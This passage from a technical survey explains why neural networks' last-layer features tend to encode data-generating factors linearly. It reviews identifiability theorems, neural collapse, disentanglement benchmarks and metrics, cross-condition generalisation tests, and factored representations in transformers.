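Now choose M pairs of classes and put the differences between their weight vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so if L′ is invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input, so the second network's features are a linear map of the first network's, however much the two networks differ internally. If L is also invertible, so is the map, and a linear probe can do equally well on either network's features.

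M independent differences require at least M + 1 classes. Language models easily have enough, but many image classifiers don't. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 classes when trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So the differences between its weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, and the theorem leaves at least 1,049 unconstrained.

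In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that the networks make exactly equal predictions. One network might give an unlikely token a probability of one in a million, while another gives it one in a billion. The difference barely affects the training loss, but it changes the log-odds by 6.9, and inverting L′ can magnify that change.

Roeder and colleagues therefore measured how similar trained networks' features are, using canonical correlation, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of features correlate best. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, a linear map aligned two networks almost perfectly after about 4,000 training steps. On CIFAR-10, using a task that required no labels, the similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, on about 2,000 sentences, and found that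 the last hidden layers correlated much better between models than three earlier layers did. The theorem does not strictly cover these models, because they have different widths and don't make identical predictions, but the result suggests that its conclusion holds approximately under looser conditions.

Agreement between networks is a weaker result than recovery of the factors, because two networks could both encode an object's position in the same nonlinear way and still satisfy the theorem.

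### From agreement to recovery

We can use the same algebra to prove recovery by replacing one network with the process that generated the data. Suppose that factors z produce the input x through a continuous, invertible function, and that the true class probabilities are a softmax of weighted sums of the factors, softmax(W\*z). This process has the form of a network whose features are the factors, so any network that matches its probabilities must have features that are linear in the factors, at least in the directions the readout uses.

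Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, gave a general version. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the class probabilities, and let the network have m features and readout weights U. They assume that training finds the lowest possible expected cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If m is at least n′, the features of every such network have the form

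h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0

The proof splits the cross-entropy into the unavoidable uncertainty about the label and a measure of the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. With enough features, some network can reduce this gap to zero, so every optimal network must do so. Its log-odds then equal the true log-odds, and linear algebra gives the term Az. The other term, ν(z), has no effect on the readout. It can be zero or any nonlinear function of the factors, so the theorem does not determine how the layer represents a factor that does not affect the label.

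The factors do not have to be independent, and in Zhou and Klindt's version where the factors determine the label probabilities, they can follow any distribution. The assumption most likely to fail is that the true log-odds are linear in the factors, which is stricter than the textbook's assumption that classes are linearly separable in the factors. The theorem shows that training will produce suitable features if the log-odds are linear.

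In the vehicle example, the log-odds may not be linear in the factors. Suppose the class is "red car or green truck" against the rest, and 90 percent of the labels are correct. The log-odds are then 4.39q − 2.20, where q = c + t − 2ct equals 1 for red cars and green trucks and 0 for the others. They are linear in q but not in colour c and type t. The same proof therefore implies that the readout's input is linear in q, but it gives no reason for the features to contain colour or type separately. In general, training recovers functions of the factors in which the log-odds are linear, and these need not be the factors a person would name.

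Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, had earlier described a process that does have linear log-odds. Each class c has a vector v_c of length 1, and the factors of its examples cluster around that vector on a sphere:

p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a round Gaussian on a sphere. A larger κ makes the clusters tighter. The omitted normalizing constant is the same for every class, so if the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes p(c | z) a softmax of κ v_c·z. The log-odds are linear in z for the same reason as with Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix.

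Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the factors up to a linear map. Many tasks don't qualify, though, because the class vectors must be numerous and spread out enough for every direction in factor space to affect the label. This takes at least one more class than there are dimensions. They also concede that a sphere is the wrong shape for some factors, such as the orientation of an object in three dimensions.

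They tested the theorem by passing simulated factors through an invertible network and training a classifier on 1,000 of the resulting examples. They then measured how much of the variance in the factors a linear map from the last layer could explain.

| Simulated data | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| Same, with 10 factors | 97.2% |
| Same, with 20 factors | 82.1% |
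| 5 factors, 10 classes, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Gaussian clusters instead | 99.6% |
| Laplace clusters instead | 85.4% |

Recovery was almost as good after the change to Gaussian clusters, so the exact distribution matters less than the theorem implies. Recovery was much worse with 20 factors or very tight clusters, even though both settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which the experiments did not have.

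### Fewer features than factors

A network with fewer than n′ features cannot match the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt proved that the best features for such a network are generally nonlinear in the factors.

The proof assumes that linear features Az are optimal and derives a contradiction. With too few features, the factors can change in some direction while Az stays at zero. The network then predicts equal probabilities for all classes along this direction, although the true probabilities change. Because the features are assumed optimal, no small local adjustment to them can lower the loss. Along this direction, that requires a sum of exponentials with different growth rates to equal zero everywhere, which is possible only if every coefficient is zero. All classes must then have the same weight vector, so the network predicts equal probabilities for every input. This contradicts optimality,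 because even a slight linear dependence on the factors would lower the loss.

In simulations with eight relevant directions and 64 classes, a nonlinear encoder had a lower error than a linear one when the network had two, four or six features. With eight or ten features, both errors were close to zero. The theorem does not limit how nonlinear the best features are, and they may be only slightly nonlinear when the network has slightly fewer features than relevant directions.

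For language models, this would be another drawback of the softmax bottleneck, though Izzo's results suggest that any shortage of features is mild on the contexts he sampled.

A network can also have fewer features than factors, provided that only n′ combinations of the factors affect the label. If few factors are active at once, these combinations may still contain enough information to recover every factor, an arrangement related to superposition. Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 factors and eight features, with one to three factors active in each example. Ordinary linear regression from the features explained about half of the variance in the factors. Lasso, which solved for the few active factors separately in each example, recovered nearly all of it. Features can therefore be exactly linear in the factors even when no linear readout can recover every factor from them.

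Independence does help with disentangling. Zhou and Klindt also proved that each feature encodes exactly one factor under much stricter conditions. The factors must be non-negative, exponentially distributed and independent given the class, and there must be as many features as factors. The features must also be non-negative, have a fixed amount of variation within classes, and have the smallest squared size that these constraints allow. Mixing two positive factors in one feature adds a positive cross term to the squared size, so the smallest solution has no mixing.

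In simulations, training approached this solution slowly. Without weight decay, only three of ten runs came close to it within a million training steps, but with enough weight decay all ten did. Moderate correlation between factors within a class barely reduced the match to the solution, so assuming independence given the class is more a convenience for the proof than a practical requirement. Letting factors take negative values, however, reduced the match sharply.

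### Concepts in next-word prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models text with a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. Each combination of yes-or-no values has its own token. A context fixes the values of some concepts, and these determine the probabilities of the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

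The model scores token y after context x as f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last layer's features and g(y) is the token's weight vector. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly represented if changing it always moves the vector in the same direction. For gender, g(queen) − g(king) would be parallel to g(woman) − g(man). If royalty also has a consistent direction, different from gender's, the four vectors form a parallelogram. A token's weight vector is then a fixed starting point plus one contribution from each concept that applies.

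They give two arguments for why this happens. The first assumes the concepts are jointly independent. Then, in any context that leaves gender and royalty open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man". Each of these log-odds is the dot product of f(x) with the corresponding difference vector. If the two dot products are equal in enough contexts, the difference vectors must agree in every direction that those contexts' features span.

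Here the marginal independence in Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook helps produce linear structure. But the theorem requires the log-odds to match even for impossible tokens. After a context that specifies a man, "queen" and "woman" both have probability zero, so the true odds between them are undefined. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the log-odds to match in every context is stringent.

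The second argument relies on gradient descent, the usual training method, and does not need independence. A context that specifies a woman rules out "king". To push the probability of "king" towards zero in that context, training must keep increasing the dot product of the context's features with g(queen) − g(king). For a context that specifies a man, training must keep decreasing the corresponding product. If the features of the two contexts stay fixed, gradient descent turns the difference vector towards the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin. The same two contexts also constrain g(woman) − g(man), so it turns towards the same direction. The proof covers only a simplified problem, in which each context specifies one concept and nothing else.

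In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. The alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, but vectors for the same concept were still more closely aligned than vectors for different concepts.

The least realistic assumption is that every token reveals every concept. The word "the", for example, reveals neither royalty nor gender. Covering every combination of 15 binary concepts would also take 32,768 tokens, slightly more than LLaMA-2's vocabulary. Linear structure still appeared in further simulations that left out some combinations and contexts, so it does not seem to depend on the complete set.

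### Predicting one part of the input from another

Another proof uses independence given the label to explain why a linear readout can work on features that a network learned without labels. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. They train a network to predict x₂ from x₁ with the least squared error, and then fit a linear readout of the label y to the network's output. The best possible prediction of x₂ is its average value given x₁. If the two parts are independent given the label, this is

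ψ(x₁) = Σ_y p(y | x₁) E[x₂ | y]

because x₁ carries information about x₂ only through the label. The prediction is a weighted sum of the class averages, with the label probabilities as weights. If these averages are linearly independent, a linear readout can recover the probabilities.

Suppose desert photographs have backgrounds with an average brightness of 0.9, and forest photographs have backgrounds with an average of 0.3. If the network predicts a background brightness of 0.78 from the rest of a picture, the probability that it shows a desert is (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 80 percent. This works no matter how complicated the relationship between the pixels and the label is.

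Exact independence given the label would fail here if overcast weather darkened both parts of a forest photograph. The predicted brightness would then reflect the weather as well as the type of landscape. Lee and colleagues call exact independence rarely satisfied, so they also proved a bound for approximate independence. With n labelled examples, the error is at most of the order of

σ²d/n + ε²_CI/β² + ε²_pre/β²

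where σ² is the noise in the labels and d is the dimension of x₂. The term ε_CI measures the departure from independence, ε_pre measures how imperfectly the network learned to predict x₂, and β is larger when x₂ depends more strongly on the label. More labelled examples shrink only the first term. The theorem also allows hidden variables, such as the weather, to account for some of the dependence. This requires x₂ to have enough dimensions to distinguish every combination of label and hidden variable.

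In a practical test, Lee and colleagues trained a network to fill in the faces in American yearbook portraits from the surrounding part of the image. They then used its output to estimate when each portrait was taken. These estimates were more accurate than those made directly from the surrounding part.

Unlike in the proofs about softmax training, the network here is trained with squared error, and the readout recovers the probabilities themselves, whereas a softmax layer requires the log-odds to be linear. The proof guarantees recovery only of the label and the hidden variables that link the two parts, so a factor that affects only x₁ may be lost.

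### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied image classifiers that were trained past the point where they classified every training example correctly. The last layer's features for each class converged towards the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. Each class's weight vector lined up with its mean, so the readout came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

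The angle follows from the number of classes. If K vectors of length r are all separated by the same angle θ and add up to zero, the squared length of their sum gives

Kr² + K(K − 1)r² cos θ = 0

so cos θ = −1/(K − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between them, and ten class means are 96.4 degrees apart. The classes are as easy to separate as they could be.

But full collapse erases every other factor. A fully collapsed network trained to tell cars from trucks maps all cars to one point and all trucks to another, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell a red car from a green one. If 90 percent of cars are green and 90 percent of trucks are red, a colour probe can still be right 90 percent of the time by predicting green for every car and red for every truck, but only because colour and type are dependent.

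Convexity helps explain why training favours collapse. For a fixed linear readout, the loss on an example of class i, −log p(i | h), is a convex function of the features h. The loss at the class mean is therefore no greater than the average loss over the class, so moving every example's features to the mean never raises the training loss. It also reduces their average squared length, unless they were already identical. If training penalises large features, as weight decay does indirectly, and the network is flexible enough to give each training example any features, the best solution has no variation within classes.

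### What decides between recovery and erasure

The calculation assumes that every example of a class has the same correct answer. In the recovery theorems, the correct probabilities vary within a class, and the network must reproduce them on unlimited new data. A vehicle halfway between a car and a truck should get a car probability near one half, and a typical car should get one near 1. A collapsed network would give both the same probability, so its features would not be optimal. A factor survives if it changes the label probabilities, even among examples with the same label.

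The simulations with very tight clusters are consistent with this. If two classes have vectors 45 degrees apart, the odds that an example exactly at the centre of the first belongs to that class rather than the second are about 19 to 1 when κ is 10, but more than two million to 1 when κ is 50. When labels are this certain, a network can reach almost zero loss without tracking the factors closely. Reizinger and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the examples crowd too closely around the class centres.

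Training on a limited set of examples until the network fits every label has a similar effect. Even if the true labels are uncertain, each training example has only one recorded label, and a flexible network can learn it as if it were certain. The recovery theorems exclude this by assuming unlimited data.

The number of classes, K, also matters because the differences between K weight vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. The theorems can therefore guarantee recovery of at most K − 1 combinations of factors, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and one for a task with two classes. By these criteria, language models should be closer to recovery, since the next word is usually uncertain and there are many thousands of possible tokens. A classifier trained for a long time on clearly labelled photographs should be closer to erasure.

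Real image classifiers can retain more than either account guarantees. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to predict the category of the object in Shapes 3D, a set of computer-generated scenes. Linear predictions of the object's size correlated with its true size at 0.21 when made from the pixels and 0.99 when made from the last layer of a convolutional network. Every category appears equally often in every size, so size does not help predict the label. The recovery theorem therefore gives no reason to expect size to be linearly readable, and full collapse would have erased it. The comparison was with pixels, not an untrained network, so it does not show that training on the labels made size readable.

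### A network with a nonlinear head

If the linear readout makes the features linear, replacing it with a nonlinear one should remove the effect. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested this on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a nonlinear output network in place of the linear layer. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden features without letting it influence them.

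The nonlinear head reached about 95 percent accuracy on new examples, while the linear probe reached only about 20 percent. Random guessing would give about 1 percent, so the probe could read part of the answer. In some runs with different random starting weights, the network arranged its number representations in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

A circle suits a linear readout. Place each possible answer r at an angle θ_r on a circle, and let the features be cos θ_r and sin θ_r. If the weights for class c are cos θ_c and sin θ_c, its score is

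cos θ_r cos θ_c + sin θ_r sin θ_c = cos(θ_r − θ_c)

which is highest when c is the correct answer. Two features are enough for all 97 classes.

The experiment shows that a network can learn a task well without making the answer linearly readable. This could not happen with a linear head, because the head is itself a linear readout and its accuracy is the network's accuracy. The experiment did not test whether a linear head also makes other factors linear.

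Saurez and colleagues present the result as evidence for their explanation, which relies on the network's architecture, over Jiang and colleagues' explanation, which relies on gradient descent. But the two explanations are less opposed than this suggests, because Jiang and colleagues' proofs also depend on the architecture. They assume that each score is a product of features and token weights, so they do not cover a nonlinear head.

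### Earlier layers

The theorems about softmax training constrain only the layer that the readout uses. Suppose we apply an invertible nonlinear map to the output of an earlier layer and undo it at the start of the next layer. The last layer and the predictions stay the same, but a factor that was linearly readable from the earlier layer may no longer be. The predictions therefore don't determine whether earlier layers are linear in the factors. The weaker agreement between earlier layers of the GPT-2 models is consistent with this.

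Saurez and colleagues try to extend the guarantee to earlier layers of transformers. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, passes it through linear maps. Their theorem shows that any property decodable through such a map occupies the same directions in every context. But their definition of these properties already requires them to be linearly decodable, so the theorem cannot establish that a transformer encodes a particular concept linearly. The linear structure found in the middle layers of language models needs further explanation.

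## Experiments in which the true factors are known

The recovery proofs rely on assumptions about how factors produce data. Researchers can't check these assumptions on photographs or text, because they don't know all the factors behind them. They therefore generate data from factors they choose, so that they can compare a network's features with the true factors and change one property of the data at a time.

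### Datasets built from factors

dSprites, a widely used example, consists of small black-and-white images of a single flat shape. Its factors are the kind of shape, its size, its orientation, and its horizontal and vertical position. 3D Shapes shows a coloured object in a simple room, and its factors include the object's colour, shape and size and the angle of view. MPI3D-Real consists of photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. It has six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of two rotations of the arm. That makes 1,036,800 combinations, and the dataset has about a million photographs.

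In these datasets every combination is equally common, so the factors are marginally independent by design. The labels let researchers count how many examples a readout needs and test the effect of leaving out chosen combinations.

### Why images alone do not identify the factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can reliably disentangle factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions that suit the data. NICE has the same difficulty with Gaussian factors, because rotating them does not change their distribution. The paper showed that the difficulty arises for any independent continuous factors.

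The construction first replaces each factor's value with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables. It then converts each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian and applies a rotation-like matrix with no zero entries, so that every new coordinate depends on every factor. Finally, it undoes the two conversions. The new coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the original factors. A generator that starts from them can produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no method can identify the true set from the images alone.

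For example, take two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, and let the matrix replace two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), while (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.97, 0.50) and (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.50, 0.97). Only the second factor differs between these points, but both new coordinates change. A linear readout of the first factor would have to give 0.9 at all three new points. Because they do not lie on a line, only a constant function can do that, and a constant cannot track the factor. So without further assumptions, unlabelled data do not guarantee recovery of the factors even up to a linear map. The theorems about softmax training avoid this problem because the labels carry information about the factors.

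The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested existing methods in practice.

### Twelve thousand models

All six methods tested are variants of the variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns each image into a mean and a variance for each of ten features, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from random values drawn with those means and variances. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises features whose distribution departs from independent standard Gaussians. The six methods strengthen or modify this penalty, in the hope that independent features will match the factors.

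Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, running each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points on each of seven datasets. They scored each model on six published measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random starting point, so a lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which runs scored higher.

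The penalties also did not fully achieve independence. They made the randomly drawn values nearly uncorrelated, but researchers normally use the means as the representation, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Locatello and colleagues tested how useful each representation was by predicting the factors from it with logistic regression, which is a linear readout, and with boosted decision trees. On dSprites and its variants, models with better disentanglement scores usually allowed more accurate predictions, though this may be because they retained more information. To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed, they divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, but this ratio did not reliably rise with disentanglement. Lachapelle and colleagues' proof implies this result for a linear readout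 with no preference for sparse weights. The result is more surprising for decision trees, which split on one feature at a time and so should benefit when each factor has its own feature.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this negative result is limited because their models did not disentangle the factors reliably, so better models might still reduce the number of labels needed. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed. It also reports that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

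### Correlated factors

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) introduced correlations between factors that are marginally independent by design in the standard datasets. In 3D Shapes, for instance, they made the object's size tend to increase with the viewing angle. A parameter σ set the typical deviation from an exact linear relationship, as a fraction of each factor's range. They trained 4,260 models, most of them with the same six methods.

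They then gave each pair of factors a score that was higher when the two were harder to separate in the features. For size and angle, the score was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and 0.38 at σ = 0.2. Uncorrelated pairs in the same models stayed at about 0.09. The score rose much less in the other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 for orientation and horizontal position in dSprites, and from 0.16 to 0.20 for the arm's two rotations in MPI3D.

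Träuble and colleagues also proved that a model of this kind cannot both fit data with correlated factors perfectly and disentangle those factors. A model with independent features for foot length and body height would generate tall people with small feet far too often, just as Ridgeway's model generates too many bearded women, so it has to mix the two factors to match the data.

A linear readout may still recover the factors when a model's features are mixtures of them. Suppose foot length a and height b are Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum has variance 3.6, their difference has variance 0.4, and the two are independent. A model with the features z₁ = (a + b)/√3.6 and z₂ = (a − b)/√0.4 therefore fits the data perfectly. Neither feature is a factor, but both factors are linear functions of the features: a = (√3.6·z₁ + √0.4·z₂)/2 and b = (√3.6·z₁ − √0.4·z₂)/2.

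In models trained on the strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes, one feature typically followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed departures from that trend. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression to replace the two features with estimates of the factors. With only 100 labels, this reduced the entanglement score from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4, almost the level of uncorrelated pairs. At σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced it from 0.38 to 0.17 and 10,000 labels only to 0.15, so some of the remaining entanglement was probably nonlinear. The linear correction also failed in some other settings, including when a factor had no natural order.

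They looked more closely at one model that had disentangled all the other factors well. They gave it images of large objects at small angles, a combination with practically zero probability in its training data. The features for these images extended the grid formed by the familiar combinations, and the decoder reconstructed the images correctly. This result is encouraging for linear readouts, but the model was chosen from 180 for its high disentanglement score.

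A small amount of extra information helped more than any of the penalties. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels for which factor differed. Many of these models disentangled the factors perfectly, even when the factors were strongly correlated.

### How powerful a readout must be

Linearly mixed factors score low on most measures of disentanglement, although a linear readout can recover them exactly. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) measures disentanglement separately from how well the factors can be recovered. It reports five scores, using probes that need not be linear.

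Disentanglement (D) asks whether each feature helps predict only one factor. If P_ij is the share of feature i's importance that goes to factor j, and there are K factors, the score for that feature is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

In the vehicle example, the feature c (colour) has all its importance in one factor and scores 1. The sum c + t divides its importance equally between colour and type and scores 0. Conversely, completeness (C) measures whether one feature is enough for each factor. Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the lowest prediction error that a probe of any complexity achieves. Size (S) is the number of factors divided by the number of features.

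Explicitness (E) measures how powerful the probe has to be. Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity, starting with a linear one, and plot the error of each against its capacity. They measure the area A between this loss-capacity curve and the lowest error it reaches, and compare it with a triangle:

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

Here κ is the capacity, ℓ_base is the error of an uninformed guess, and ℓ_best is the lowest possible error, usually zero. A score of 1 means that the simplest probe does as well as any other. The score is 0 if the curve falls in a straight line from the uninformed guess to a perfect prediction.

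Suppose the uninformed guess has an error of 0.6, and probes with capacities of 0, 5, 10 and 15 have errors of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The lowest error is 0.05. The curve lies on average 0.15 above it between capacities 0 and 5, for an area of 0.75, and 0.025 above it between 5 and 10, for an area of 0.125. The triangle has an area of ½ × 15 × 0.6 = 4.5, so E = 1 − 0.875/4.5, or about 0.81. If the linear probe had reached 0.05, E would be 1 even though the prediction would still be imperfect, so explicitness has to be read alongside informativeness. If both equal 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the factors are recovered up to a linear map.

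Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores for MPI3D-Real, using small neural networks as the more powerful probes:

| Representation | Features | D | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors with noise | 7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 7 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 10 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Same, with a stronger penalty | 10 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
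| Raw pixels | thousands | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The mixed factors and the ordinary autoencoder have almost the same disentanglement score, but a linear readout can recover the true factors directly only from the mixed factors. Strengthening the penalty tripled the disentanglement score and barely changed explicitness.

The score for raw pixels shows that explicitness (E) also tends to increase with the size of the representation. A linear probe on thousands of pixels has far more weights than one on ten features. In autoencoders without the independence penalty, E was 0.72 with ten features and 0.93 with 500, although informativeness (I) was at least 0.99 for both. A wide layer can therefore make factors easier to read without disentangling them.

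The explicitness score also depends on the type of probe. With random forests, which combine decision trees, the score for the linearly mixed factors fell from 1.0 to 0.72, because a tree handles one feature at a time.

To see whether the scores predict usefulness, Eastwood and colleagues trained linear readouts on 30 representations for 14 new tasks. Average performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness and only 0.15 with disentanglement. The high correlation with explicitness is not very surprising, because half the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors and the other half were to predict whether a factor exceeded its median, so a representation with linearly readable factors was bound to do well. The low correlation with disentanglement is more informative, since it held even on tasks so closely tied to the factors.

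### Training on some combinations and testing on others

A probe can also succeed on every combination in its training data and fail on the rest. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, devised a test for this called cross-condition generalisation performance. They train a linear readout on some combinations of factors and test it on others. For the vehicles, one could train a colour readout on trucks alone and test it on cars, whereas an ordinary test would use new pictures of trucks. They average the readout's performance over all the ways of choosing the training combinations, and call a variable abstract if the readout does better than it would if the combinations lay at random places in feature space.

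If colour and type are the only two features, a colour boundary learned on one type of vehicle also works on the other. Adding their product as a third feature makes the XOR classes separable, but the colour boundary may then fail on the other type. Suppose the features are c, t and m·c·t, where c is 1 for green vehicles and 0 otherwise, t is 1 for cars and 0 for trucks, and m sets the size of the product feature. A maximum-margin readout trained on cars computes the score c + m·(m·c·t) and calls a vehicle green if the score exceeds ½ + m²/2. A green truck scores 1, so the readout classifies it correctly only if m is less than 1. A small product feature therefore makes XOR separable and still lets the colour readout generalise.

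Bernardi and colleagues showed the difference with handwritten digits from 1 to 8. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether each digit was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Linear probes on the second hidden layer could read nearly all of them with high accuracy, but only the two divisions the network had learned passed the cross-condition test. If each digit forms a tight cluster, a probe with 101 weights has only eight points to separate, so the success of the ordinary probes is unsurprising given Cover's formula.

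The same gap appeared in recordings from monkeys that had to switch between two sets of rules without a cue telling them when. Shortly after an image appeared, a linear readout of neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex correctly identified which rules applied about 90 percent of the time, but its cross-condition performance was at chance.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked when training produces abstract representations. They started with five independent Gaussian variables and used a network to scramble them into a representation of nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4 percent of the units were active at a time. Linear readouts of this representation worked where they had been trained but generalised poorly. They then trained a second network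 on several binary classification tasks at once, each of which divided the space of the five variables with a random hyperplane.

They applied two versions of the cross-condition test to the last hidden layer. In the first, they trained a linear classifier for a new task on half of the variable space and tested it on the other half. In the second, stricter version, they did the same with a linear regression that predicted a variable's exact value.

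With one task, the features collapsed onto a single line, as expected from neural collapse. With two tasks, the representation was mostly two-dimensional and still lost most of the information about the five variables. With eight tasks, the classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time on the untrained half. With nine, the regression explained more than 80 percent of the variance there, even though the training labels recorded only which side of each boundary an example fell on.

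Johnston and Fusi explain this by counting dimensions. The correct answers to P tasks on D variables vary in roughly min(P, D) dimensions, because the tasks all depend on weighted sums of the same variables. Training strengthens the part of the representation that these answers share. Once P exceeds D, this part can contain all the variables, and the network reuses it for further tasks.

Making one class much more common than the other had little effect on the number of tasks needed. When each task applied to only part of the variable space, the network needed 14 tasks to pass both tests. It also needed 14 to pass the regression test when each training example had a label for only one task.

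The network did not learn abstract representations of the variables when it was trained only on tasks that had nothing in common. To create these tasks, Johnston and Fusi divided each variable's range into two or three intervals, which gives 32 or 243 cells, and assigned each cell to a class at random. Many of the resulting tasks resemble XOR in more dimensions. When training included 15 hyperplane tasks, the representation stayed strongly abstract even with 45 of the random tasks added.

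When Johnston and Fusi used inputs in which even similar values of the variables produced unrelated activity, classifiers still generalised to the untrained half, but regression fell to chance. When a network pretrained on photographs first processed images from dSprites and a set of rendered chairs, classifiers generalised well and regression moderately well.

These experiments build in the textbook's assumption, since a hyperplane task is by definition linearly separable in the factors. They show that if the assumption holds for enough different tasks, training makes the factors linearly readable in a way that carries over to new combinations. They do not show that the tasks people care about have this form. The factors also do not end up disentangled. Linear mixing does not affect Johnston and Fusi's tests, so a layer can pass them perfectly even if no unit encodes only one variable.

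### Transformers and hidden parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied the question in next-token prediction. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations had its own token, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no indication that a token such as 347 stood for five separate symbols.

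To predict one process as well as possible, a network must track three numbers that summarise the information in the earlier tokens about the process's hidden state. These numbers are subject to one constraint, so they vary in two dimensions. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every joint combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens so far, because the joint probabilities are then products of the separate ones.

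Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance in the network's features. After training it took 11, close to the predicted 10 and far below the 135 that the joint version would need. Linear regression could recover the numbers for each process. To find where the network represented each process, Shai and colleagues varied one while keeping the symbols of the others fixed. Each process occupied its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. This separation began in the vectors assigned to the tokens, before the first layer of the transformer.

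The main experiments used a network 120 units wide, which was too narrow to hold all 242 joint dimensions. A network 480 units wide, with ample room for them, gave similar results, which suggests that lack of room was not what made the narrower network use fewer dimensions.

In another experiment, the network again represented the processes' states separately, even though the states were correlated. They were correlated because each process in a chain depended on the symbols produced by those before it. The tokens reveal these symbols, so the states were still independent given the tokens.

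Shai and colleagues then broke this independence too, by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. A token that looks unlikely for one process is probably noise, so it should count for less in tracking the others as well. The separate representation can't capture this link. Even so, the networks first compressed their features to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when there was little noise, such as ε = 0.2, but with more noise they later expanded into extra dimensions and predicted better.

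Shai and colleagues interpret the early compression as a built-in preference for separate parts. It could also reflect a general tendency to learn the strongest patterns first, since most of what is predictable about each process probably comes from that process alone. The preference is not specific to transformers, because simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, two older designs for sequences, also had features closer to the separate version, though less clearly at larger widths.

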